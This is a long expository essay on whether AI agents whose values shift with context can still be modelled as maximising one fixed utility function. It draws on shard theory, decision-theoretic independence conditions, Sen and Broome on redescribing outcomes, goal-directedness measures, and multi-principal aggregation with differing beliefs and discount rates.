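*AI agents have contextual utility functions* supports the first premise with a counting argument. Suppose there are three states of the world and two contexts, and each state is either good or bad. There are 2³ = 8 ways to label the states if context makes no difference, but 2⁶ = 64 if the labels can differ between contexts. Only one in eight of the possible functions ignores context, and that share shrinks very quickly as the number of states and contexts grows. According to the post, a network starts out random, so its initial values are much more likely to depend on context.

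This is evidence about where training starts, but only weak evidence about where it ends. Almost all random networks also play chess badly, yet training can produce one that plays well. The result depends on whether training rewards an agent for treating contexts alike.

Some critics of shard theory think that broad training leads agents to pursue reward itself. For example, a robot rewarded for fetching juice that always comes in yellow pouches might learn to fetch yellow things. If the trainers add red pouches and lemons, fetching yellow things no longer reliably earns reward. As the range of tasks grows, fewer features accompany reward every time, so training increasingly favours systems that pursue reward over those that pursue imperfect substitutes. A system that pursued reward in every context would have one objective, contrary to the first premise. One critic who made this argument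 agreed that trained agents don't always pursue reward, but considered the assumption that they do a decent first approximation.

Defenders replied that developers don't want systems that chase reward, and will change the training when they notice a system doing so. The critic answered that developers need a second measure of success to notice this, so they end up selecting for a high score on the two measures together. Another reply was that training never covers everything, and that a capable agent can foresee how a reward would change it. People who know that cocaine is addictive can avoid it all their lives, so the drug never changes what they want. The argument from broad training is therefore strongest for an agent that can't foresee or influence the rewards it will get.

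A more awkward problem comes from within shard theory. Some shards may lead an agent to act strategically in all contexts, and shard theorists expect these to gain control over time. For example, a health shard might make someone take a route that avoids the sweet shop, so the sweets shard never becomes active and reward never strengthens it. In a simple model, an agent follows one of two shards, with odds of e^d to 1 in favour of the stronger, where d is the difference in their strength. If the two start equally strong and reward strengthens only the health shard, the odds of following it rise from even to about 20 to 1 when d is 3 and about 148 to 1 when d is 5.

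If real training works like this, selection produces context-dependent values at first and then erodes many of them. The first premise would still hold for systems early in training, but the claim that more selection doesn't bring agents closer to strong coherence would be weaker. But the model doesn't show that only one shard survives. Several strategic shards could remain, and their weights might still vary with context.

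Other critics accept much of the first premise but draw a different lesson from it. Turner sketched a way to train an AI to care about diamonds. One critic objected that an AI trained only around diamonds would never learn to think well, and that the rewards needed to teach it to think would create other values, such as using its memory efficiently. The AI might also come to value glittering things, or being near diamonds, instead of diamonds. Like shard theorists, this critic therefore expected reward to produce a jumble of values, and agreed that many human values are active only in a narrow range of situations. For example, someone may be psychologically unable to kill a hundred thousand people one after another but able to drop a nuclear bomb. The critic doubted that anyone could predict which of the conflicting values would survive once the AI reflected on them.

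These disputes are hard to resolve partly because shard theorists began without a precise definition of a shard or a procedure for finding one in an agent. The first premise requires that an agent's behaviour divide into pieces that serve different ends, or that trade the same ends off at different rates. Showing that the pieces apply in different situations isn't enough, because a perfect utility maximiser's behaviour also varies by situation. It brakes at red lights and accelerates at green ones, both for the same end. One later proposal would identify shards with recurring patterns in the changes that reward training makes to a network, which researchers could at least measure.

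### What an AI should answer to

DragonGod's argument is a prediction about how intelligent systems turn out. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) is more concerned with what AI systems should aim at, and its case depends on human values being context-dependent, whether or not the values of AI systems are. The paper criticises what it calls a preferentist approach, which holds that preferences adequately represent human values, that rationality means maximising the satisfaction of preferences, and that an AI system should satisfy the preferences of one or more people.

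The first objection Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise is that a preference only orders two options and leaves out the reasons for the ordering. If you know only that someone prefers one film to another, you can't tell what they would think of a third. You could predict that better if you knew that they preferred the first because it was funny, and what they find funny. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore treat preferences as something people construct from values such as humour, health and honesty.

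They propose a model of human decisions with three stages. In the first, a person evaluates the options, using a separate procedure for each value. Judging whether an action is helpful, for example, means working out what the other person is trying to achieve and whether the action furthers it. In the second, the person commensurates the values, which means weighing them against each other in a way that depends on context. In the third, the person decides what to do. The evaluations correspond to the scores in the gating formula, and commensuration to the gates.

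The model allows for more than the gating formula does, however. A person may commensurate values by giving one absolute priority over another, or by keeping one within certain limits while maximising the rest. Commensuration may also fail. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone who must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. That person may have a preferential gap, like Thornley's agent with the egg and the album. The formula can't represent such a gap because it always produces a total for each option. The model describes how people's reasons lead to decisions and is not a design for AI systems. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also note that people often act from habit without going through all the stages.

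They conclude that learning a reward function from people's choices is suitable only for narrow tasks in which people are willing to weigh their values on one scale. An AI system with a broad remit can't simply aim to satisfy a person's preferences, because those preferences change over time and conflict across contexts. Suppose someone asks an AI assistant on Sunday to order only healthy food for the week, then asks for crisps on Thursday night. A record of both choices isn't enough to determine which one the assistant should follow.

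Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that the system should instead follow the normative standards of its social role, in this case those of a good assistant. The people it affects should negotiate and agree on these standards, and different systems should have different ones. A good assistant might order the crisps but mention Sunday's request, because it respects the user's current decision and remembers what the user was trying to do. Designers can then deal with conflicting preferences without first working out which set of weights is the user's real one.

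Roles have their own conflicts, though. An adviser's role may call for both candour and kindness, so the standard needs to cover how to balance them at a patient's bedside. If it does, it already contains a gating function, with the advantage that people can read, dispute and revise it. Otherwise, the system needs a gating function of its own.

A system that follows role norms might still count as a utility maximiser. In a reply to *contra strong coherence*, one commenter imagined an agent whose utility depends on how well an ideal observer would rate its conformity to a rule. Another participant said that this agent is a utility maximiser like any other, since it consistently maximises utility. The first commenter agreed but saw a practical difference, because a designer who thinks only in terms of utility functions may find it hard to come up with such an agent.

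## Writing the context into the objective

No fixed function of candour and kindness scores could describe the adviser who was blunt at the office and gentle at the bedside. The simplest remedy for a defender of the single objective is to give the function one more input. Let x be an answer, c a context, vᵢ(x) the answer's score on value i, and wᵢ(c) the weight of that value in that context. Then

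U(x, c) = w₁(c) × v₁(x) + w₂(c) × v₂(x) + … + wₙ(c) × vₙ(x)

is a single function that never changes. It gives the blunt answer 8.4 at the office and 4.4 at the bedside, and the gentle answer 5.0 and 7.5. An adviser who maximises it makes both of the original choices.

This is the gating formula from shard theory in different notation and with a new interpretation. Shard theory uses it to describe how several influences combine to produce a choice. Here it is a utility function that ranks outcomes, and an outcome now consists of an answer plus the setting in which someone gives it. DragonGod's premise that no shard has a fixed weight can therefore be true even though a single fixed function exists.

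The formula lets the weights vary but keeps the rule that sets them fixed. If learning changes that rule too, a defender of the single objective can add the agent's past to the inputs and treat the learning process as the fixed part. The commenter who thought that the process that forms and edits shards might itself count as an immutable goal was making this kind of argument.

But a fixed process isn't necessarily a goal. A country can keep the same procedure for amending its constitution for two centuries, and nobody could work out from the procedure what the country is trying to achieve. The commenter had in mind a more purposeful process, one that picks the shards that work better in a given context, and "better" implies a standard. But the agent may not aim at that standard, just as animals don't aim at spreading their genes.

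### Functions that are not sums

A sum with constant weights is only one kind of utility function. Someone who prefers red wine with beef and white wine with fish has a consistent ranking of dinners, even though how much they value red wine depends on the main course.

Decision theorists call the missing condition preferential independence. A group of attributes is preferentially independent of the rest if the levels of the other attributes don't affect how the agent ranks options that differ only in that group. The economist Gérard Debreu proved in 1960 that a sum of separate functions, one for each attribute, represents the agent's ranking if at least three attributes matter, the ranking is continuous, and every group of attributes is preferentially independent of the others. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa, in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), turned conditions like preferential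 independence into questions an analyst can ask a client before choosing a formula.

The adviser fails the condition when candour, kindness and the room are treated as three attributes. It ranks the pair (10, 2) above (4, 9) at the office and below it at the bedside, so its ranking of the pairs depends on the room. No sum of the form f(candour) + g(kindness) + h(room) can produce this reversal, because h adds the same amount to both answers in any one room and so can't affect the choice. U(x, c) can produce it because it multiplies the scores by weights that depend on the room.

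Weights can also appear to shift when there is no separate context at all. For choices between gambles, Keeney and Raiffa describe a condition called utility independence, under which the agent's ranking of gambles over one attribute doesn't depend on the level of the other. If this holds in both directions for two attributes y and z, the utility function has the form

u(y, z) = a × f(y) + b × g(z) + k × f(y) × g(z).

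The last term is an interaction. Suppose f and g run from 0 to 1, with a = b = 0.2 and k = 0.6. Going from no candour to full candour then adds 0.2 if the answer is completely unkind and 0.8 if it is completely kind. Candour counts for four times as much in the second case, even though the function is the same.

Shelly Kagan criticised the same mistake in moral philosophy in "The Additive Fallacy" (1988). Philosophers often describe two cases that differ in a single factor, find that the factor makes no moral difference there, and conclude that it makes no difference anywhere. For example, killing an attacker in self-defence may be no worse than letting the attacker die, but it doesn't follow that killing is never worse than letting die. The inference works only if each factor adds a fixed amount to the overall verdict. If factors can multiply or cancel one another, a single moral principle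 can make the same factor decisive in some cases and irrelevant in others.

The step from "no shard has a fixed weight" to "no single function" relies on the same assumption, which also affects a statement by Turner that *contra strong coherence* quotes. Turner denies that planning sensibly for dogs and diamonds gives a person "space-time-additive preferences" about them, "such that I use one utility function in all contexts". Preferences are additive over space and time if the value of a history is the sum of the values of what happens at each place and moment. Someone who thinks a tenth dog matters less than the first, or that a dog matters more in a home without one, doesn't have such preferences, at least if the sum treats each place separately. But they could still use one utility function everywhere. Turner may be right to deny both additive preferences and a single utility function,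 but a defender of the aggregate objective needs only the single function.

### What the extra input costs

Adding the context lets a single function describe the agent, but if anything may be added, no observation could count against that description. Rohin Shah makes this point to argue against reading much into expected utility. Grace illustrates it with a creature that just twitches on the ground. DragonGod's construction, which rewards an agent for whatever it actually did, makes every twitch optimal. AI Impacts notes that a function over outcomes also works if it rates the actual history above all others.

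Suppose the adviser has to choose between the same two answers, one blunt and one gentle, in each of ten rooms. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns of choice. If utility depends only on the scores, and there are no ties, the adviser must give the same answer in every room. The claim that the adviser maximises such a function therefore rules out 1,022 patterns, but it rules out none if utility may also depend on the room.

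The function also stops being a useful summary. Twenty outcomes make 190 pairs, and a utility function describes the choice in every pair with twenty numbers. But if each choice has its own context, and the context is part of the outcome, the 190 choices involve 380 different outcomes, so the function would need 380 numbers to describe 190 choices.

The weighted formula constrains choices more than this, provided that contexts are broad. If the adviser makes fifty choices at the office and fifty at the bedside, a single exchange rate between candour and kindness has to account for all fifty choices in each setting. If the weights are positive, the formula also rules out choosing an answer that scores lower on both values than another available answer. The formula constrains choices less as contexts become narrower, until each choice has its own pair of weights.

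Grace accepts the construction but thinks it leaves out the agent's internal workings. She imagines two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple is happy just sitting there. In the other car, one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will let the other have their way. A preference for staying put would explain why both cars are stationary, but the second couple will probably settle their argument eventually and drive off. So a function that fits what the cars have done so far may give the wrong reason for it, and therefore a wrong prediction of what happens next.

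The same could be true of two advisers who make identical choices. One may have a settled view of what each setting calls for, while the other has two drives that override each other. Grace admits that it isn't obvious what inside a creature corresponds to a preference, so this test is hard to apply to anything less familiar than a couple in a car. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, also calls his argument technically sound, but says it misses an important connection between the von Neumann–Morgenstern assumptions and goal-directed behaviour.

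Facts about training could also narrow the range of functions. If trainers grade a system on later results, going round in circles will lower its score, so the system is unlikely to end up valuing that for its own sake. This is a good reason to doubt that trained systems resemble the twitching creature, but it depends on how people train them and doesn't follow from the coherence argument alone.

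### Limits on redescription

The aggregate coherence hypothesis is empty if any feature at all may be used to distinguish outcomes, but the adviser is a counterexample to it if no feature of the setting may be used. Economists and philosophers have proposed rules that allow only some features to count.

Amartya Sen (1993) argued in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. In his example, a dinner guest can take the last apple in the fruit basket or have nothing, and politely has nothing. If there had been a second apple, the guest would have taken the first. Both choices fit the guest's aim of having an apple without taking the last one, but an observer who lists the options as "this apple" and "nothing" will conclude that the second apple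 reversed the guest's preference.

On Sen's argument, redescription is legitimate when it reflects something the agent is actually trying to do, whatever that may be. It is as legitimate for a guest who cares only about leaving an even number of apples in the basket as for a polite one.

The philosopher John Broome proposed a stricter rule in *Weighing Goods* (1991). Outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Broome's example is Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering and staying at home to visiting Rome, but chooses mountaineering over staying at home. His preferences seem to go in a circle. Maurice explains that staying at home would be cowardly if he had turned down mountaineering, but not if he had turned down Rome. If these are two different outcomes, there is no circle. On Broome's rule, they are different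 only if it is rational for Maurice to care whether staying at home was cowardly, and his explanation alone doesn't establish that it is.

The drawback of this rule is that consistency is no longer purely formal. Two people who agree on every choice Maurice would make may still disagree about whether he is consistent, because they disagree about what it is rational to care about.

In *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, Dietrich and List (2016) aim to explain and predict choices rather than judge them. On their account, an agent sees an option as a bundle of properties and pays attention to only some of them. A shopper may notice that a yoghurt is low in fat and tastes of cherries, but not whether its producer uses sustainable methods. Dietrich and List therefore explain choices using a function that gives the properties that matter to the agent in each context, and a ranking of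 bundles of properties that stays the same across contexts.

Context can enter such an explanation in two ways. It can change which properties the agent pays attention to, as when only some settings make a person think about their diet. Dietrich and List call this context-variance. Or the agent may care about a property that involves the context itself, such as whether taking a particular slice of cake would be polite. They call this context-relatedness. Their example is a professor who votes for a university reform if the dean and president have followed the proper procedures, and against the same reform if they haven't. The professor cares about procedure in both cases, and the vote changes only because the facts about procedure differ.

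Either kind of adviser could make the original two choices. Suppose one adviser always cares about whether an answer would hurt someone who is ill. A blunt answer could do that at the bedside but not at the office, so the adviser's choices differ while its concerns stay the same. This adviser has a good claim to a single objective. Another adviser doesn't think about kindness at the office, so it stops serving one of its ends there. Dietrich and List suggest that context-variance often accompanies bounded rationality and that context-relatedness often accompanies more sophisticated behaviour, such as following norms, but they don't claim that either always does.

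Their framework limits redescription only if the list of properties is restricted. If "it is four minutes past three on a Tuesday" can be one of the properties an agent cares about, the framework can explain any choices.

### Role, audience and wording

The rules give different results when applied to particular changes of context. Suppose the adviser has the same two sets of comments on a colleague's draft to choose from on two occasions, and gives the harsh one as the official examiner and the gentle one as a friend. By Sen's standard, this is consistent if the adviser accepts the norms of each role. Broome's rule probably allows it too, because people don't rely on a friend's verdict in the same way as an examiner's. Dietrich and List could explain it by the adviser's lasting concern for doing what the role requires.

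It is harder to excuse the adviser who paid to change a note on Monday and paid again to change it back on Tuesday. The patient would hear the same answer in the same bed on the same day, wherever the adviser was when it altered the note. Unless the adviser has some duty at its desk that it doesn't have elsewhere, there is no reason to care where it was, and under Broome's rule the two notes that read Y are the same outcome. The adviser's preferences therefore conflict. A function that takes the adviser's location as an input still fits every choice, but a defender can't use it under that rule.

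Answering two audiences differently is easy to justify if the same answer would affect them differently. Bluntness may help a colleague fix a mistake but only frighten a patient. Suppose, though, that an adviser praises a plan to people who like it and criticises it to people who don't. Under Sen's standard, this is consistent if the adviser wants to please its listeners, but inconsistent if it wants to give them its honest opinion. Broome's rule might allow it too, since it can be rational to want to be liked. An agent can pass both tests and still be two-faced, because its listeners might not approve of the single objective it follows.

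Wording is the clearest case for limiting what gets written into the objective. Dietrich and List cite experiments by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in which people reversed their choice between the same two options after the experimenters slightly changed the description, taking care to keep the information the same. Suppose the adviser recommends an operation that "eight in ten patients survive" and advises against one that "two in ten patients die from". Broome's rule treats these as the same operation, and so does Sen's approach unless the adviser has some aim that the wording itself affects. The reversal is then a real inconsistency. Dietrich and List can still explain it as context-variance, since one description draws attention to survival and the other to death. That explanation helps predict what the adviser will recommend, but it doesn't make the two recommendations serve one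 end.

In practice, a change of wording often carries information. A patient who asks "Is it really that bad?" may want reassurance, while one who asks "How bad is it?" may want the facts. So if an agent's choices vary with the phrasing, an experimenter has to show that the phrasings gave the agent the same reasons before counting the result as evidence against a single objective.

### Fixing the inputs in advance

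Investigators can make the hypothesis testable without first agreeing on what it is rational to care about. Dietrich and List observe that the claim that a preference relation explains someone's choices is falsifiable once the set of options is fixed. In their example, an agent picks an apple when it can have an apple, a banana or a coconut, but picks the banana when it can have only an apple or a banana. No ranking of the three fruits fits both choices. So investigators can state which features may distinguish outcomes before they look at the choices, and refuse to add features afterwards to rescue the theory.

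MacDermott, Fox, Belardinelli and Everitt, in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), offer a way to put a number on the result. They start with a candidate utility function and consider a range of imaginary agents, from one that ignores the function and chooses at random to one that always picks the best option. In a one-off decision, the imaginary agent picks option x with a probability proportional to

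exp(β × U(x)),

where β measures how reliably the agent pursues the function. The score is how much better than random guessing the best of these imaginary agents predicts the real one, on a logarithmic scale. If there are several candidate functions, the investigator uses the one that predicts best.

The adviser's two choices show what this adds. Random guessing gives each answer a probability of one half. If utility depends only on the scores, the imaginary agent must give the blunt answer the same probability, p, in both rooms. With half the conversations in each room, its average advantage over guessing, in bits, is

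½ × log₂ p + ½ × log₂(1 − p) + 1.

This is never greater than zero, and it reaches zero when p is one half. So no function of candour and kindness predicts this adviser better than tossing a coin. If three-quarters of the conversations are at the office, the best p is three-quarters and the score rises to about 0.19 bits, but only because the adviser is blunt more often than not. If the function can also depend on the room, the predictions can be as close to certain as you like, and the score approaches 1 bit, the maximum with two options.

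The measure improves on a yes-or-no answer. A creature that twitches at random scores zero under any utility function, because no function predicts random twitches better than chance. But the investigator still has to decide which inputs to allow, because a larger set of functions that includes a smaller one can never score worse on the choices already observed.

Choices in a new context can test this. A function whose input is the label "office" or "bedside" predicts nothing about a conversation in a garden, but one whose input is whether the listener is ill predicts that the agent will be gentle with a patient there and blunt with a healthy colleague. Dietrich and List see this as an advantage of describing options by their properties, since an agent's attitude to a property in familiar situations is evidence about its attitude to that property in unfamiliar ones. If the prediction fails,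 the function only recorded past choices.

In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), Everitt and other colleagues later tested how fully a model uses its abilities to pursue a goal it has been given. They estimated those abilities from simpler subtasks, then compared the model's performance on the whole task with what the abilities should allow. This measures effort towards a known goal within a task, so a model could score very well and still have no objective common to all its tasks.

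### The scale between contexts

Even with the right inputs, choices within each context leave part of the function unknown. Multiply the adviser's bedside utilities by 10. The blunt answer now has a utility of 44 and the gentle one 75, and the adviser is still gentle at the bedside. Nothing changes at the office. Adding 1,000 to both bedside utilities makes no difference either. In general, for each context c, one can replace U(x, c) with

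a(c) × U(x, c) + b(c),

where a(c) is any positive number and b(c) is any number at all, and every choice within every context stays the same. This holds for gambles too, provided that all of a gamble's outcomes belong to the same context.

Economists know this difficulty from the theory of state-dependent utility, which deals with goods whose value depends on circumstances, such as money in sickness and in health. Because of this difficulty, the weights in the adviser's two rooms are not yet comparable. Candour has a weight of 0.8 at the office and 0.3 at the bedside only because each pair of weights adds up to 1 by convention. An observer who saw only choices within each room could tell that candour matters more relative to kindness at the office than at the bedside, but not whether the adviser cares more about candour itself at the office.

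Finding the common scale requires a choice that affects both contexts. Suppose the adviser has time to prepare for only one conversation, and in the other an automatic system will send the answer the adviser likes less. Preparing for the office conversation gains 8.4 − 5.0 = 3.4, and preparing for the bedside conversation gains 7.5 − 4.4 = 3.1, so on the original scale the adviser prepares for the office conversation. If bedside utilities are ten times as large, the bedside gain is 31, and the adviser prepares for the bedside conversation instead.

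One such choice shows only whether the multiplier, k, is above or below a threshold. The adviser prepares for the patient if 3.1k is greater than 3.4, which means k is greater than about 1.1. A gamble can give the exact value. Suppose the adviser is indifferent between getting its preferred answer at the office for certain and getting its preferred answer at the bedside with probability q. Then 3.4 = q × 3.1k, and if q is 0.11, k is about 10.

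An observer can learn the multiplier a(c) from these trade-offs but not the added amount b(c), because the adviser will be in both conversations whatever it decides. To find b(c), the observer has to see the adviser choose which conversation to have. On the original scale, a blunt talk at the office is worth 8.4 and a gentle one at the bedside is worth 7.5, so the adviser would go to the office. Adding 1 to each bedside utility would raise the gentle talk to 8.5, so the adviser would go to the bedside instead, but it would still say the same things there.

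Beliefs can also make it hard to infer an agent's weights from its behavior. If the adviser isn't sure that either conversation will happen, the expected gain from preparing for the patient is the probability of the bedside conversation multiplied by 3.1k. An adviser who thinks that conversation ten times as likely behaves like one who cares about it ten times as much. Someone who buys a lot of health insurance may expect to fall ill, or may expect money to matter much more to them if they do. An observer needs independent evidence of the agent's beliefs to separate the two explanations.

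The common scale matters to the dispute because an agent might not have one. If the adviser never makes a choice that affects both rooms, a single function and two unrelated functions predict exactly the same behaviour, so the two sides cannot disagree about its choices. If it does make such choices, they can conflict. With the same two conversations still to come and the same beliefs about them, it might choose at the office to prepare for the office conversation and at the bedside to prepare for the patient. The first choice requires k to be below about 1.1 and the second requires it to be above, so no value of k fits both.

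## Shifting weights that follow from a fixed objective

An adviser whose plans conflict like this has no single objective. But the weights an observer infers from an agent's choices can change even when the agent's objective stays the same. A defender of the aggregate objective can explain such changes without making the context part of the outcomes.

### What the agent has and what it believes

Suppose an agent owns *a* apples and *k* kiwis, and its utility is √a + √k. The function treats the two fruits alike, but each extra apple adds less utility than the one before. A fifth apple adds 0.24, while a thirty-seventh adds 0.08. For small trades, the agent's exchange rate is √k / √a kiwis per apple, so it depends on what the agent already has.

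| Apples | Kiwis | Kiwis per apple |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 36 | 3 |
| 16 | 16 | 1 |
| 36 | 4 | 1/3 |

Apples seem to count for nine times as much in the first row as in the last. The adviser's exchange rates, 4 at the office and 3/7 at the bedside, differ by about the same factor. This utility function is a sum with one term for each fruit, so exchange rates can shift even when the goods don't interact.

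Unlike the adviser, this agent can't be led through a series of trades that leaves it with fewer kiwis and no more apples, because every trade it accepts raises the same total utility. With 4 apples and 36 kiwis, its utility is 8. If it buys an apple for 2 kiwis, its utility rises to about 8.07. Selling the apple back for 1 kiwi would reduce its utility to about 7.92, so it refuses. An experimenter who suspects that a change of room alters an agent's weights therefore has to keep its holdings the same in both rooms.

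A change in beliefs can have a similar effect. Suppose the adviser wants only one thing, which is for a patient to take a medicine. It thinks a blunt warning works 90% of the time on a calm patient but 20% of the time on one who panics easily, while a gentle warning works 60% of the time on either. If q is the probability that the patient panics easily, the blunt warning works with probability

0.9 × (1 − q) + 0.2 × q = 0.9 − 0.7q.

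The blunt warning's chance of working is greater than 0.6 only if q is below 3/7, or about 0.43. The adviser first puts q at 0.2, which gives the blunt warning a 76% chance, so it plans to be blunt. Then a nurse mentions that the patient fainted when last given bad news. The adviser raises q to 0.7, which lowers the blunt warning's chance to 41%, and decides to be gentle. An observer who took candour and kindness to be the adviser's goals would record a large shift in their weights, although both were only means to the same end.

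*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) makes a related point about AI assistants that learn people's preferences from their choices. An assistant and a person with the same preferences may still decide differently if their beliefs differ. But an observer can explain away any inconsistency by inventing beliefs, so this explanation needs testing. In the medicine example, an experimenter could tell the adviser how the patient reacts to bad news. If the adviser would still be blunt in one room and gentle in the other, the difference wasn't due to uncertainty about whether the patient would panic.

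### Two principals who disagree about the facts

Beliefs can also shift weight between goals that an agent pursues for their own sake. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) considers two people, called principals, who want a machine to act for them both. They have different goals and different beliefs about the world. Each knows what the other believes, and neither will change their mind. Before the machine starts, they must agree on its policy, a rule for what it will do after any series of observations. A policy is Pareto optimal if, judged by each principal's own beliefs, no other policy would be better for one without being worse for the other.

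A robot that serves several principals could give each one's utility a fixed weight, as a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi recommends for people who share the same beliefs. Critch uses a cake example to show why this fails when beliefs differ. Alice and Bob each get a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to their robot and 10% sure that it will look green. Bob believes the reverse. Suppose the robot gives Alice the whole cake if it looks red and Bob the whole cake if it looks green. Each then expects a utility of 0.9 × 30 = 27, more than the 20 from half the cake.

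A robot with fixed weights can't follow this policy. If Alice's weight is r and Bob's is 1 − r, giving Alice the cake scores 30r, giving it to Bob scores 30(1 − r), and splitting it scores 20. The robot therefore splits the cake if r is between 1/3 and 2/3, whatever colour the cake looks. Outside that range, it always gives the whole cake to the same person. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, two options tie, but either Alice or Bob still never gets a whole cake.

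The correct weights follow from the objective that the principals agreed on at the start, which was to maximise

w₁ × (first principal's expected utility) + w₂ × (second principal's expected utility).

Each expectation uses that principal's own probabilities. An outcome that follows a series of observations h therefore counts towards the first principal's expected utility in proportion to P₁(h), the probability that this principal gave to h. To carry out the original plan after seeing h, the machine has to weight the principals by w₁ × P₁(h) and w₂ × P₂(h). If the weights are to add up to 1, the first principal's new weight is

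w₁ × P₁(h) / (w₁ × P₁(h) + w₂ × P₂(h)).

Suppose the two start with equal weights, and the machine observes an event to which they gave probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3. Multiplying each weight by the matching probability gives 0.45 and 0.15, and dividing by their sum, 0.60, gives new weights of 0.75 and 0.25. If the machine had observed that the event did not happen, the products would have been 0.05 and 0.35, and the new weights 0.125 and 0.875.

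The second principal can accept this rule because they expect to benefit from it. They think there is a 70% chance that their weight will rise to 0.875 and a 30% chance that it will fall to 0.25, which gives an average of about 0.69. The first principal also expects their own weight to average about 0.69. Critch compares the policy to a bet, and both sides can expect to win only because they disagree. If both had given the observation a probability of 0.9, the weights would have stayed equal.

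Critch proves that a policy for a machine serving two principals is Pareto optimal exactly when it is the best policy for a single imaginary problem. In this problem, the toss of a biased coin at the start determines both how the world works and whose utility counts. The machine never sees the result, but its observations are evidence about it. A principal's weight at any moment is the probability, given those observations, that the coin landed their way, so the weights shift as the machine updates its beliefs, while the objective stays fixed.

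Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, tested a simple agent acting for two principals on a grid with two goals. The first principal wanted it to reach goal 1 and believed that its moves always worked. The second wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that each move had a 20% chance of failing. In a world where moves always worked, the agent set off towards goal 2, but after eight successful moves it turned and went to goal 1. Each success had multiplied the odds in the first principal's favour by 1/0.8 = 1.25, or by about 6 over eight moves.

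In a world where moves could fail, the agent's first move failed. The first principal had considered this impossible, so their weight fell to zero and the agent went to goal 2. Desai and colleagues also estimated what the losing principal would expect at each step. In the first run, the second principal thought the agent had a good chance of reaching goal 2 until it turned away, and then their expectations fell sharply. A principal in that position might want to end the cooperation, because the objective was fixed in the original agreement and they may no longer like it.

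Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, objects that such agreements are wasteful when the robot has better information than its principals. Suppose the robot correctly assigns a probability of one half to the cake looking red. By that probability, the colour-based policy gives Alice and Bob 15 each on average, while splitting the cake would give them 20. Pitis concludes that people should try to align the principals' beliefs.

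The theorem is harder to apply to the values inside one mind, because each value would need its own predictions. The baby in Pope and Turner's example seems to have one model of the world that all its shards can use, so the shards would have no differing predictions to bet on. Still, Critch suggests that some people might approximately follow the rule. To them, a shift towards one utility function might feel like discovering the answer to a moral question.

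The rule can't explain a shift that the agent foresees. In the example with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, the machine's own probability for the observation is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6. The expected value of the first principal's next weight is therefore 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.5, the same as the current weight. The adviser, by contrast, knows on Monday that candour will count for less when it visits the patient on Tuesday.

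### Goals that fade at different rates

A foreseeable shift can still follow from a fixed objective if the agent discounts its goals at different rates. A discount factor is how much a reward one step away counts compared with the same reward now. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward five steps away counts for 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, of its full value. With a factor of 0.6, it counts for about 0.08.

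Suppose an agent gives two goals equal weight at the start, then discounts rewards from the first by a factor of 0.9 per step and rewards from the second by 0.6. Viewed from the start, rewards at step five count for 0.59 if they come from the first goal and 0.08 if they come from the second. To carry out its plan when it reaches step five, the agent must weight the goals in the same proportion, at about 0.88 and 0.12.

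Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, give the general formula. If goal *i* starts with weight wᵢ and has discount factor γᵢ, its weight after t steps is

wᵢ × γᵢᵗ / (w₁ × γ₁ᵗ + w₂ × γ₂ᵗ + …).

Their model concerns a group of people with different discount factors. They prove that the group's preferences are time consistent if and only if the weights follow this formula. Time consistency means that the best plan today is still the best plan tomorrow. If the group instead went back to its original weights at every step, its preferences would be time invariant, meaning that it would rank future prospects the same way whatever the date, but it might abandon its own plans.

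Pitis illustrates the danger with an agent that chooses between work and play each day. Play earns 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, while work earns 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds the two discounted totals with equal weights.

| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

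The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But if the agent goes back to equal weights each day, it will face the same table and play every day, which is the worst of the four plans. If it instead multiplies each weight by that goal's discount factor, the weights on the second day are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Working from then on is now worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, and playing once more before working is worth 0.25 + 2.43 = 2.68, so the agent works as planned.

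Pitis proves that this problem is general. If goals may have different discount factors and the agent's preferences about the future must depend only on its current state, no method of combining the goals meets all of his conditions. Each goal's preferences, and the agent's overall preferences, must satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern assumptions and be time consistent. The agent must be indifferent between two prospects if they rank equally under every goal. The method must also work for any set of goals and let each of them affect the agent's preferences.

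The core of the proof is short. Let γ be the discount factor of the combined objective. Time consistency with fixed weights then requires

w₁ × γ₁ = w₁ × γ and w₂ × γ₂ = w₂ × γ.

Neither weight is zero, so γ must equal both γ₁ and γ₂. No number equals both 0.9 and 0.6.

Pitis solves this by letting the combined reward depend on history. At each step, the agent multiplies every goal's weight by that goal's discount factor, so it only needs to remember one extra number per goal. Pitis leaves the overall discount factor open but mentions the highest individual factor as one option. With an overall factor of 0.9, the reward for work in the example stays at 0.3, while the reward for play shrinks by a factor of 0.5/0.9 each day, from 0.5 to 0.28 and then 0.15. Play therefore beats work only on the first day. If the extra numbers count as part of the agent's state, one unchanging function again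 describes all its choices.

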